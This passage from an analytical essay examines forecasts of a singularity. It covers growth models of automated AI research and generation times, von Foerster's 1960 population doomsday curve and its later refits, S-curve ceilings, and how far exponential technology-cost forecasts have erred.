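| 10 | 3.3 | 9 | 20.6 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 9.9 | 36.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 9.99 | 49.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 9.99999 | 74.9 |

With *r* = 2, the time needed to grow by another factor of ten shrinks toward zero, whereas on the exponential it stays constant. If the periods are years, two forecasters who disagree about whether the important level is 100 or 1,000 will predict dates only 33 days apart. Choosing between a million and a billion changes the date by about five minutes.

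All the uncertainty is instead in the value of *t\**. If the initial growth rate is 8% rather than 10%, *t\** moves from 10 years to 12.5, and the date of every high threshold moves with it. Changing the exponent from 2 to 1.8 has the same effect. The formula for *t\** divides by *r* − 1, so a small error in *r* matters most when *r* is close to 1. For example, cutting the exponent from 1.2 to 1.1 doubles *t\**.

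The last column shows why this should not be applied too widely. With an exponent of 1.1, the curve also reaches infinity at a finite date, but when it hits a thousand times its starting level, half the time to *t\** still remains, so the choice of threshold still matters a good deal. Threshold dates fall close together only near *t\**, and a curve with an exponent only slightly above 1 is already enormously high by the time it gets there.

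### How economists get an exponent above 1

Economists who model AI research usually begin with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces technology:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

*A* is the level of technology, *L* the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is positive, because researchers find the easy ideas first. *A* therefore appears to a power below 1, so with a fixed number of researchers, technology cannot grow even exponentially.

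AI changes what *L* means. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and *A* measures how efficiently their software uses computing power. The effective number of researchers is then the stock of computing *C* multiplied by *A*. Putting *CA* in place of *L* gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If *C* stays fixed, this is the equation at the head of the section with *r* = 1 + λ − β. Every gain in efficiency enlarges the workforce, and efficiency reaches infinity at a finite date when λ is larger than β, because the extra labour then more than makes up for the extra difficulty. Much of this literature instead uses *r* for the ratio λ/β, which differs from Ord's exponent but passes 1 at the same point. Since *A* is efficiency here, Ord remarks that the equation describes a labour explosion more than an intelligence explosion.

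The numbers are still rough. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, who argue that automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to a field that has thousands. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) use the working paper's central estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that software initially improves at a pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. This gives an exponent of 1.39, and the equation reaches infinity after 16.65 months. They present this as an illustration, not a forecast. The result depends on a λ well above Jones's limit of 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. With λ = 1 and the same β, the exponent would be 0.99 and there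 would be no singularity.

Work that AI systems cannot do can also lower the exponent. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, stress that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve. If a research project has ten steps that each take a day, and machines make nine of them instantaneous, the project takes one day instead of ten, and further progress on those nine steps cannot shorten it.

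Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that Jones's equation lets the number of researchers substitute for their quality, so that enough first-year students would outdo the best researcher alive. His model therefore separates efficiency, the work a unit of computing does on tasks that AI can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only humans can do still hold research back, and if only capability improves, the same computers are spread over more tasks without adding labour. Efficiency and capability each have their own ratio of returns, and whether there is a singularity depends on the smaller ratio.

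His estimate for capability is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency it is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both ratios exceed 1 in 49% of his simulated draws, but he warns against reading that share as the probability of an explosion. Earlier estimates he collects range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. The evidence falls on both sides of 1, and *t\** is most sensitive near that value.

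Li and colleagues calculate how this affects the date, assuming a spread of values for the ratio λ/β with a 90% interval from 0.727 to 2.094, taken from the September working paper. This gives a 74% chance that a singularity exists. If it does, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite even if a singularity is certain to come, because ratios barely above 1 put the date arbitrarily far away.

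Even if λ and β were known exactly, the date would still be somewhat uncertain. If progress comes as many improvements of 1% at random moments, 90% of the dates in the same paper fall between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each improvement is a doubling, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. Every random event in this model is an improvement, so chance can change the date but can't prevent the explosion. Kendiukhov also allows setbacks. In simulations where the smooth curve reaches infinity after 100 periods, he found that large enough fluctuations could prevent an explosion within 200 periods.

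People can also lower the exponent deliberately. Li and colleagues show that moving a fixed share of AI labour to other work, such as safety research, only delays the singularity. If the share instead rises with capability, from 47% at ten times today's level to 85% at a thousand times, the exponent falls to 1 and growth becomes exponential.

### Feedback that arrives in steps

All these equations assume that each gain feeds back at once. In practice, AI systems improve in rounds, and each round takes time. Ord's examples range from decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process, to months for a better way of training a large model, to seconds for changes to the software wrapped around a model. He calls the length of a round the generation time, and most of his paper is about its consequences.

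Suppose first that every round takes one year and adds *A*² to the level *A*. Starting from 1, the sequence runs

$$1,\ 2,\ 6,\ 42,\ 1{,}806,\ 3{,}263{,}442,\ \dots$$

The solution of the smooth equation *dA*/*dt* = *A*² reaches infinity after one year, when the stepwise process has reached only 2. After ten years the stepwise process has reached a number with 209 digits. This growth is superexponential, specifically double exponential, but it never becomes infinite, because only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same holds for any rule, however fast the growth, as long as no round takes less than some minimum time.

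So the rounds have to get shorter. If $T_n$ is the length of the *n*th round and $\Delta A_n$ the gain it brings, Ord's theorem is that *A* reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \text{ is finite} \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite}$$

He calls the first part the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes fit infinitely many steps into a finite stretch. The second part is that the gains must eventually carry *A* past every level. A process must meet both to reach infinity at a finite date.

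Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a process that meets both conditions in 1985. In it, the researchers who double computing speed are themselves programs running on the computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the researchers then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then half a year, then a quarter. These periods add up to four years, by which time the speed has doubled infinitely many times. Moravec later found that the speed need not double each round. The total time is still finite if the *n*th generation of machines is *n*² times as fast as the first, because the rounds then shrink as 1, ¼, 1/9. If it is only *n* times as fast, the rounds shrink as 1, ½, ⅓, and their total grows without limit.

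This is the same border as in the blow-up condition, but it now applies to the length of the rounds instead of the size of the gains, which hardly matter. Ord compares a process whose rounds shrink as 1/*n*, while *A* is multiplied by 2^*A* each time, with one whose rounds shrink as 1/*n*^1.01 and whose gains dwindle as 1/*n*. Only the second reaches infinity at a finite date, but it grows very slowly for a long time. If its first round takes a year, its singularity comes after about a century, and after a million rounds, about thirteen years from the start, *A* has gained only about 14. Whether a process has a singularity depends on how it ends, so it is a very poor guide to which process first passes any level that people care about.

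Li and colleagues get a matching result from a different kind of equation. They make the AI workforce depend on the technology of some months earlier, because improvements take time to put to use. Any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity. With a three-month delay and the estimates above, the logarithm of *A* eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Their proof would not cover a system in which part of the feedback was instantaneous.

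Rising growth rates are therefore poor evidence of a coming singularity. Ord imagines that some measure of AI grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues, *A* grows as

$$e^{0.05t^2}$$

with *t* in months. That is about 1,300 times the starting level after a year and three trillion times after two, and it is finite at every date. On a hyperbola the rates climb differently, because the reciprocal of the growth rate falls by equal amounts. Rates of 10%, 15% and 30% at monthly intervals would fit one, and it would reach infinity a month later.

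### From human speed to a ceiling

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that take seconds cover only a small part of what goes into a better AI system, and he expects them to run out of improvements if nothing else changes. He gives no measurements for this, and suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times. But it is hard to see how generation times could approach zero for any process that involves training a model or making a chip.

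If the rounds do have a minimum length, and each one improves *A* by a constant percentage, he expects an intelligence explosion to go through four phases. Growth begins as an exponential at the speed of human research. As AI systems take over the work, the rounds shorten and the growth rate climbs, making the curve superexponential. When the rounds can get no shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential. Finally, *A* approaches a ceiling and levels off. The ceiling might come from the limits of intelligence itself or, much earlier, from the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data.

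Solomonoff's example shows the middle of this sequence if no round can take less than a month. The rounds last 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later round lasts one month. After four years, when the original version becomes infinite, this one has completed six doublings and runs at 64 times its starting speed. Its speed then doubles every month, growing about 4,000-fold in a year. A forecaster who had fitted a hyperbola to the first few rounds would have been right to expect a change near the end of year four, but the change is that the growth rate stops rising.

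### Why use a curve that has to fail?

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek distinguish a growth rate that rises without bound from output that becomes infinite in finite time. They say that basic physics rules out infinite output, but that it equally rules out exponential growth that continues forever. Economists still use exponentials for the periods in which they fit, and hyperbolas should be treated the same way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states the usual expectation that frictions in finite systems typically slow the growth long before the singularity and bend it into an S-curve.

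Ord defends singular models by arguing that a hyperbola may fit for only a short time and still fit over a huge range of levels. For example, 10/(10 − *t*) increases a hundredfold between *t* = 9 and *t* = 9.99, which is less than a tenth of the time from *t* = 0 to the singularity at *t* = 10. If the hyperbola predicts that increase better than an equally simple exponential does, and explains why growth is speeding up, it is useful even if it stops fitting immediately afterwards.

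People disagree about what level of machine intelligence would count as the Singularity. Kendiukhov also argues that *t\** is a latest date for every definition, because a curve that goes to infinity passes every level. This would be an advantage over an exponential, where each definition has its own date, but the curve must break before *t\** and passes only the levels below the break. In the version of Solomonoff's example with a one-month minimum, *t\** would have been an excellent guide for a threshold of 50 times the starting speed, but more than a year too early for a threshold of a million times. No one could have distinguished the two cases from the fitted hyperbola.

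## What became of forecasts whose curves did have a singularity?

The best-known date to come from a fitted hyperbola is Friday 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and two of his students published it in *Science* in November 1960. In *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), they calculated that the world's population would become infinite on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The date has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive.

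### Why more people might mean faster growth

A population of *N* people grows by *aN* a year, where *a* is the birth rate minus the death rate. In the logistic model, *a* falls as *N* rises because crowding increases competition. Biologists had found that the model described fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well. Von Foerster and his students granted that a bigger population makes it easier to find a mate, but thought the extra competition outweighs this advantage.

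They used game theory to argue for an exception for creatures that can communicate. Animals that can't communicate play against one another, and one's gain is mostly another's loss, whereas those that can communicate form coalitions. In the extreme case, the whole population acts as a single player against nature, and every new member may strengthen the team. Hazards then do less damage, living conditions improve, and *a* rises with *N*. They cited the long build-up of human societies, the growth of cities and the spread of mass communication as evidence.

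They turned this into an equation by assuming

$$a = a_0 N^{1/k}$$

which makes the speed of growth proportional to *N* raised to the power 1 + 1/*k*. That exponent is above 1 for any positive *k*, so the population follows a hyperbola:

$$N(t) = \frac{K}{(t^* - t)^k}$$

They introduced the dependence of *a* on *N* as weak, but the dependence they fitted to the data was strong. With their fitted *k* of 0.99, doubling the population slightly more than doubles its percentage growth rate. The argument about coalitions gives a reason why growth would speed up as the population grows, but not why it would speed up that much.

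### How 2026.87 became a Friday

A search of the literature produced 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, after the team had dropped those that seemed to copy one another. They then chose the constants that made the squared misses as small as possible:

$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

The exponent had an error of ±0.009 and the date an error of ±5.5 years. The curve was typically off by about 7%. Each doubling on this curve takes about half the time left before the date, so the first doubling after 1960 would take 33 years, the next about 17, and the one after that about 8.

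Because 2026.87 is rounded to a hundredth of a year, it could mean any time from the evening of Thursday 12 November to the morning of Monday 16 November. That range includes Friday the 13th, which was also von Foerster's birthday. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) gives the birthday as a sign that the exercise was partly a joke. The fit narrows the date only to an eleven-year window, from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032.

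That window is still open, but the forecast is wrong even if the date is moved to its latest year. With *t\** in 2032 and the other constants unchanged, the formula would give about 33 billion people in November 2026.

The team argued that the date could be trusted because earlier forecasters would have come close to it. They calculated that, with the evidence available at the time, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own margin at about ten years, and added that they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation. The 4% comes from dividing 69 years by the whole period since Christ, which makes little sense for a hyperbola that climbs from under three billion to infinity in those 69 years.

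### The curve against the record

Pielke (2026) calculated the formula's values for 1960, 1990 and 2020 in *Doomsday Friday*. The other values in the middle column come from the same formula.

| Date | The 1960 curve | World population |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |
| Start of 1990 | 5.0 billion | over 5 billion |
| Start of 2000 | 6.9 billion | a little over 6 billion |
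| Start of 2020 | 26.6 billion | just under 8 billion |
| 1 July 2026 | about 470 billion | 8.3 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 billion |

StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) reproduces the July 2026 figure from the United Nations' 2024 projections, along with a growth rate of 0.83% for the year. The UN estimated that the population reached 8 billion in November 2022, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025), so the 2020 entry is safely below that number. The curve had reached 8 billion in 2003.

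The hyperbolic growth forecast was good for about thirty years. In a retrospective in *Science*, summarised by *Nautilus*, the economist Javier Birchenall finds that it consistently outperformed demographers' own projections, which were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s.

In March 1961, *Science* printed letters from critics of von Foerster's paper, including one by Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961), in *Doomsday*. The letters and von Foerster's reply filled eleven pages. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), mathematicians and demographers called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", while von Foerster and his students defended both the mathematics and the conclusions. In April 1962 they published a second paper in *Science*, on the difference between "projections" and "forecasts". Umpleby's bibliography, *Papers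 on World Population*, shows that later work turned to whether population growth was keeping to the forecast. The mathematician James Serrin published a check, "Is Doomsday on Target?", in *Science* in July 1975, and Umpleby followed with "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987.

The population was ahead of the curve in both years. It passed 4 billion in 1974, when the curve gave 3.5 billion, and 5 billion in 1987, when the curve gave 4.7 billion. An infinite population was still absurd in 1987, but the critics in 1961 could not have used that absurdity to predict growth over the next quarter of a century.

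### When did they part?

SciTechDaily says the population fell behind the curve in about 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still has it ahead in 1994, halfway to doomsday, and *End of the world in 2026?* dates the change to around 2000. The disagreement is small and probably comes from the population estimates, which differ by about as much as the gap between the population and the curve. By the usual dates for each billion, the world reached 5 billion more than two years before the curve did and 6 billion more than three years after it, so the two crossed in the early or middle 1990s.

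The growth rate had fallen below the curve's much earlier, at some point in the 1970s. Between 1960 and 1974 the population grew by about 2.1% a year, against 1.7% on the curve. Between 1974 and 1987 it grew by about 1.7% a year, against 2.2% on the curve. The population had built up enough of a lead by then to stay above the curve for roughly two more decades after the rate dropped. Anyone who checked only the population total, as Umpleby's title invites readers to do, would have thought the forecast was holding up very well.

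*Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) uses UN estimates in which the growth rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in 1963 and fell below 1% by 2020. On von Foerster's 1960 curve, it would have reached 14% by then. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen remarks in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Von Foerster's paper came out about three years before the peak, and nobody had the UN's figure for 1963 at the time.

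The acceleration ended because births fell. Pielke attributes the fall to families choosing to have fewer children as incomes rose, schooling spread and people moved to cities. This is a difficulty for the theory of coalitions, because von Foerster and his students had used the growth of cities as evidence that population growth would speed up. Cities may have helped people cooperate, but they also seem to have made large families less attractive, which the equation did not allow for.

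The forecast was conditional, though. According to the paper's subtitle, doomsday would come if the population kept growing as it had over the previous two thousand years. The paper ends by recommending that people prevent this with a "peoplo-stat", some means of holding the population constant, which would require halving the birth rate and reducing the average family to a little over two children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to SciTechDaily. The average woman has 2.3 children, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. The population is still growing, partly because the large generations born earlier are having children of their own.

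### Later fits, later dates

Four decades after the original paper, Johansen and Sornette tried again in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), using UN population figures up to 1998, an estimate of world output over the same two thousand years, and stock indices going back as far as 1790. They started from the logistic equation, with a ceiling that technology raises as the population grows. If the ceiling rises fast enough, it no longer limits the population, which then follows a hyperbola.

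They couldn't simply let a computer pick the best date, because many combinations of date and exponent fitted almost equally well, with typical errors that differed by only a few percent. So they fixed the date at 2030, 2040 and 2050 in turn and looked at how straight the data became on a graph with logarithmic axes. The later dates fitted the recent figures better and the early figures worse. When they left the date free, the population data gave 2078, with an exponent of about 1.9, compared with von Foerster's 0.99.

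To narrow this down, they added oscillations to the curve, with the intervals between peaks shrinking by a constant ratio as the date approaches. This gave 2052 ± 10 for both the population and the economy. They give physical reasons for expecting such oscillations but acknowledge that an extra degree of freedom is bound to improve a fit. The agreement between the two series is also less impressive than it sounds, because the dates come from different kinds of curve. For output and share prices, they fitted the hyperbola to the logarithm of the data, partly to reduce the effect of inflation, and a quantity whose logarithm is hyperbolic grows enormously faster than an ordinary hyperbola.

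All of these results fall outside the error of ±5.5 years that von Foerster and his students had stated. That range measured how far the date could move if the population followed their formula and the 24 estimates scattered around it. It did not cover the chance that another formula would fit as well, or that forty more years of data would shift the date. Both seem to have happened, since growth had been slowing for about three decades by 1998. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that an exponent of 1.17 with an even later doomsday, around 2100, also matches reasonably well by eye.

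In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko examines world population from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He finds that it grew exponentially for thousands of years, doubling about every 1,440 years. Growth then gradually became superexponential, and only around 1700 did it become hyperbolic, following a curve with a singularity in 2030. He connects the change to hyperbolic growth with the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, because the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide between 1700 and 2000 was proportional to the rise in population.

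The 1960 formula has the same weakness in its early part. It puts the population two thousand years ago at about 95 million, whereas Johansen and Sornette give roughly 300 million. For 1804, when the world reached its first billion, the formula is only 15% too low. So the claim that a single law had held for a hundred generations looks wrong, though the law did well for the last ten or so. Birchenall makes the related point that a forecaster in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the invention of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

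Yakovenko's date is close to von Foerster's but means something else. On a hyperbola with an exponent of 1, the reciprocal 1/*N* falls along a straight line that hits zero at *t\**. In this century, he finds, 1/*N* has been bending away from that line. He describes the bend with a formula that physicists use for two energy levels that approach each other and then veer apart:

$$N(t) \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{(t^* - t)^2 + \tau^2}}$$

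The constant τ keeps the denominator from reaching zero near *t\** but has little effect far from it, where the curve is practically the old hyperbola. With τ at 32 years, the population reaches a rounded peak in 2030, and its decline mirrors its rise.

David Roodman's 2020 study of gross world product, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, produces a spread of dates for the singularity. His growth equation includes random shocks whose effects accumulate, so two simulated histories with identical constants can reach infinity in different years. The spread accounts for chance, which von Foerster's ±5.5 years left out, but it still depends on growth being hyperbolic.

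Some researchers have fitted hyperbolas to lists of major events instead of population figures. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, use two such lists, with entries from the origin of the Milky Way and the advent of life to the emergence of democracy, and get singularities in 2029 and 2027. Lists like these have the same problem as Kurzweil's countdown chart, since people remember recent landmarks best. The fitted rate for the first list is 2.054/(2029 − *t*) events a year. If that held, about three landmarks of comparable importance would have occurred between the start of 2020 and November 2026, and there would now be roughly one a year.

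Bellina and colleagues don't claim that. In their model, existing things combine to form new ones in steps of fixed length, so, as in Ord's stepwise example, there is a singularity only if a smooth curve replaces the steps. The stepwise and smooth versions diverge as the singularity date approaches, so Bellina and colleagues warn against using the fitted values for long-term prediction.

They also derive the population hyperbola from the number of possible pairs of people, which grows as *N*². This is an odd basis, because a larger population doesn't lead each couple to have more children, and von Foerster had already considered the supply of mates and set it aside. But cooperation against nature, a ceiling that technology keeps raising, and the counting of pairs all lead to nearly the same curve, so a good fit gives little evidence of which mechanism is at work or what might stop it.

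### A broken model or a change of regime?

Since no population can be infinite, the modest reading of a fitted *t\** is that the model must stop working before that date.

A forecaster who can name an outside limit on the growth rate can work out a latest date for the end of a trend with a singularity. If human beings cannot sustain growth of more than 4% a year, von Foerster's 1960 curve had to fail by early 2002, when it passes that rate, nearly 25 years before its singularity. With a limit of 3%, it had to fail by the end of 1993. Von Foerster could have done this sum in 1960, but it would not have shown him that the end was only a few years away.

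Johansen and Sornette attach more meaning to the date. They write that singularities are idealisations which do not exist in reality "but foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". They draw on physics, where a quantity heading for infinity can be a sign that a material is about to break or change phase, though friction and the finite size of the system keep the quantity finite. Bellina and colleagues also allow that one can interpret a singularity as a sign of profound transformation to come.

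An engineer can test this reading in a laboratory by loading a hundred specimens until they break and counting how often the fitted date was close to the actual one. World population provides only one case, and its growth began to slow long before any of the fitted dates. Johansen and Sornette put the peak growth rate in 1970, about 80 years before their singularity. They argue that 80 years is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied, so the slowdown is part of the transition, which humanity has probably already entered.

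This division by two thousand years, which also made von Foerster's extrapolation look short, makes the claim very hard to refute. If a change 80 years early counts as a success, one 80 years late presumably does too, which gives a window from about 1970 to 2130. The UN expects the population to peak in the mid-2080s, so that would also count. It would be hard to find a 160-year period since 1700 without some important change in how people live and reproduce. The slowdown was also thirty years old when Johansen and Sornette published, so they used their model to explain it after the event.

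History gives their reading some support, but it fits the modest reading equally well. Centuries of accelerating growth did end within a lifetime of the fitted dates, and someone who in 1960 had taken the hyperbola as a warning of upheaval would have been closer to the truth than someone who expected the acceleration to continue. But a curve whose next doublings take 33, 17 and 8 years will outpace human reproduction within a few decades, whether or not its *t\** has any significance of its own.

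A forecast of a regime change is testable only if it states a quantity, a direction and a margin in years beforehand. Yakovenko comes closest to this. He treats *t\** as the date of a peak and expects the population to stop growing in about 2030. So far the UN's figures don't support his forecast. His formula implies growth of less than 0.4% in 2026, and the UN's estimate is more than twice that. The UN projects that the population will pass 9 billion by 2037 and 10 billion by 2058, then peak at about 10.3 billion more than half a century after his date. By the early 2030s, national censuses and birth registers should show which forecast is more accurate.

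## Can the data show in advance which curve we are on?

Yakovenko's forecast and the UN's already differ, but other competing curves are nearly identical over the period for which we have data and diverge only later. A forecaster who wants a date has to choose between them before they diverge.

### Exponential or vertical asymptote?

Moravec's family of curves, (*n*/(*n* − *t*))^*n*, shows how long a curve that becomes infinite at a finite time can stay close to an ordinary exponential. With *n* = 100, the curve becomes infinite at *t* = 100. The table compares this curve with the exponential.

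| *t* | Exponential: *e^t* | (100/(100 − *t*))^100 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.39 | 7.54 | 2% |
| 5 | 148 | 169 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | a factor of about 240 million |

A forecaster has to fit the exponential to the same data, and the fitting hides most of the 14% gap. An exponential that starts 1.6% lower and grows 2.6% faster stays within 2% of the singular curve from *t* = 0 to *t* = 5, while the quantity grows 169-fold. The population estimates that von Foerster used were typically 7% away from his curve. With data that rough, nobody could tell these two curves apart at *t* = 5. Moravec and Kurzweil preferred different equations, but they agreed in their letters that past data was not enough to choose between the equations.

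More precise data would not show which curve we are on either, because whether a process reaches infinity depends on how it behaves at levels it has not reached yet. Suppose a quantity follows *dA*/*dt* = *A* until it has grown a billionfold, and from then on follows *dA*/*dt* = *A*²/10⁹. It grows exponentially for about thirty doublings, then reaches infinity in less than one and a half of its earlier doubling times. Ord concludes that returns measured over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless the forecaster makes strong assumptions about the form of the curve.

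He still counts it as limited evidence for an explosion if *A*'s speed rises more than in proportion to *A* over the range that researchers have measured. He would also consider evidence about how far generation times can fall. But measurements of machine intelligence are rough, and a tiny difference determines the outcome near the border, where Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency lies.

The choice of scale can also change the apparent curve. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating of players. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of beating a given opponent, and they have improved exponentially on that measure. Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better.

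### When does a ceiling show?

An exponential and the logistic curve that it resembles early on differ by a simple amount. When the logistic has covered a fraction *p* of the distance to its ceiling, the exponential is higher by

$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

of the logistic's own value. That is 11% at a tenth of the ceiling, 15% at 13% of it, and 100% at half.

Modis suggests that most people would accept a 15% gap between the exponential and the S-curve as clear. At that point the ceiling is still about seven times the current level. But an exponential delayed by only a fifth of a doubling time would show the same shortfall. For chips that double their transistor count every two years, that is five months, so one late product would look the same. The quantity reaches half its ceiling only 2.7 doubling times after the gap reaches 15%.

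He argues against the Singularity without having to spot the bend early. He says that all natural growth that looks exponential turns out to be the start of an S-curve, and that growth below a tenth of its ceiling is too small to affect society seriously. So once a trend is visibly changing the world, it can grow only about tenfold more, which is far too little for what Kurzweil describes. In one of his examples, American oil, an exponential fitted cumulative production as well as a logistic did until 1951, when the cumulative total had reached about 20% of its ceiling. Cars had replaced almost all horses by the early 1930s, when the total was at about 7%.

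The rule about seedlings doesn't hold for computing. Computers were already changing society in 2005, when, by Kurzweil's figures, a dollar bought less than 0.01 per cent as much computing as in 2023. The ceiling must be at least as high as the 2023 level, so computing in 2005 was far below a tenth of it.

S-curves have had some successes. Modis fitted one to American AIDS deaths up to 1988, when other forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic. His curve levelled off at 2.3% of all deaths, and the figures for the next few years followed it closely. He also fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to 28 milestones since the Big Bang, and the two described the past almost equally well. The logistic curve put the next milestone in 2033. The exponential curve, which he rightly distrusted, put the next ones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with one every six days by 2022.

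His ceilings have proved too low, though. Modis wrote in 2012 that American internet use had already reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population. It did follow an S-curve, as he said, but more than nine in ten Americans now use the internet. He also wrote that use outside the United States and the European Union would rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years. About six billion people now use the internet worldwide, so even if everyone in America and the EU is online, the figure for the rest of the world must be nearly 70%. He did expect growth to resume eventually in places such as India and Africa, but only after about a decade of slow growth, and there was no such lull.

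He thought the number of transistors on a chip could grow at most eightfold. Intel's Poulson processor, which he expected to support the S-curve when it arrived in 2012, has 3.1 billion transistors, so the ceiling would be about 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip from 2023, has 92 billion. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Apple's chip includes graphics circuits and his series covered Intel processors. Still, going from 3.1 billion to 92 billion in eleven years means doubling every 27 months, only slightly slower than the doubling every two years described by Moore's law.

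Modis also used product lifetimes to locate a ceiling. Kurzweil grants that individual technologies level off, but says that new S-curves keep replacing them. Modis answers that the whole series follows a larger S-curve, and that product lifetimes show its progress because they lengthen until the midpoint and then shorten. Windows XP had lasted longest of Microsoft's operating systems, and its two successors only a little over half as long. He concluded that Windows technology would be 69% to 80% exhausted by 2012 and would reach its end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 then went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP had. If the longest-lived version marks the midpoint, the midpoint had moved fourteen years later.

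Modis's ceilings differ most for world population. His S-curve for 1900 to 2009 flattens on a graph whose scale stops at ten billion people. His fit to the whole period since Christ has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, in the year 2700. He says the population has covered 23% of this curve, but six billion is only about 0.3% of 1.75 trillion. Citing an error study he published with Debecker in 1994, he gives the larger ceiling an uncertainty of up to ±75%, at 90% confidence. The bottom of that range is still about 440 billion, more than forty times the top of the other graph. He thinks both fits could be right if further S-curves follow the present one.

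A range of ±75% runs from 0.25 to 1.75 times the estimate, a factor of seven. By the crossing formula, that moves the date of the bend by 2.8 doubling times, or less than six years for transistors. But the range only applies if a single logistic describes the whole process, and the forecasts for the internet and Windows failed because growth continued after a logistic was supposed to have ended. Forecasters who date a ceiling or an explosion are relying on data that don't exist yet.

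### How wrong have exponential forecasts been?

Forecasters can estimate something more modest, which is how far an exponential trend usually strays from its forecast. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. They model the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift:

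$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Each year the log cost *y* changes by an average amount μ, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper, plus a random shock *n* of typical size *K*. The shocks add up, so a bad year raises the cost in every later year, whereas in an ordinary trend-line fit the cost is expected to return to the line.

This matters for anyone looking for a ceiling, because a few bad years in a row can look like a bend in the curve. Modis supports his S-curve for American GDP by showing that it fits the data much better than an exponential does (a chi-square of 1,112 against 3,250, where smaller is better). But a logistic with a high enough ceiling is practically an exponential, so it can never fit much worse, and his test treats each year's error as independent of the last. If the shocks add up, some of the apparent bend may be due to chance.

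For a forecast τ years ahead, based on *m* yearly changes, the random walk gives a squared error of about

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from not knowing the true μ. The second term is larger when the forecast period is longer than the historical record.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from past dates. Each time, they fitted the trend to the previous five changes in cost and compared the forecast with what happened. They made 6,391 such forecasts, looking up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew as the forecasts looked further ahead, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because good years tend to cluster together, as do bad years. Their corrected formula allows for this and matches the record well.

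They apply it to solar modules, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. With their constants, the actual price has roughly a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 1.6 of the forecast after five years, 2.1 after ten and 3.2 after twenty. They put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

We can convert an error in price into an error in a threshold date by finding when each edge of the range crosses the threshold. The next table does this for two of the technologies, using the corrected formula and each technology's constants, and counts from the last year of each record.

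| Threshold | Central forecast | Two-in-three range |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor price falls to a tenth | 4.6 years | 3.4 to 6.3 years |
| Transistor price falls to a thousandth | 13.8 years | 11.3 to 17.1 years |
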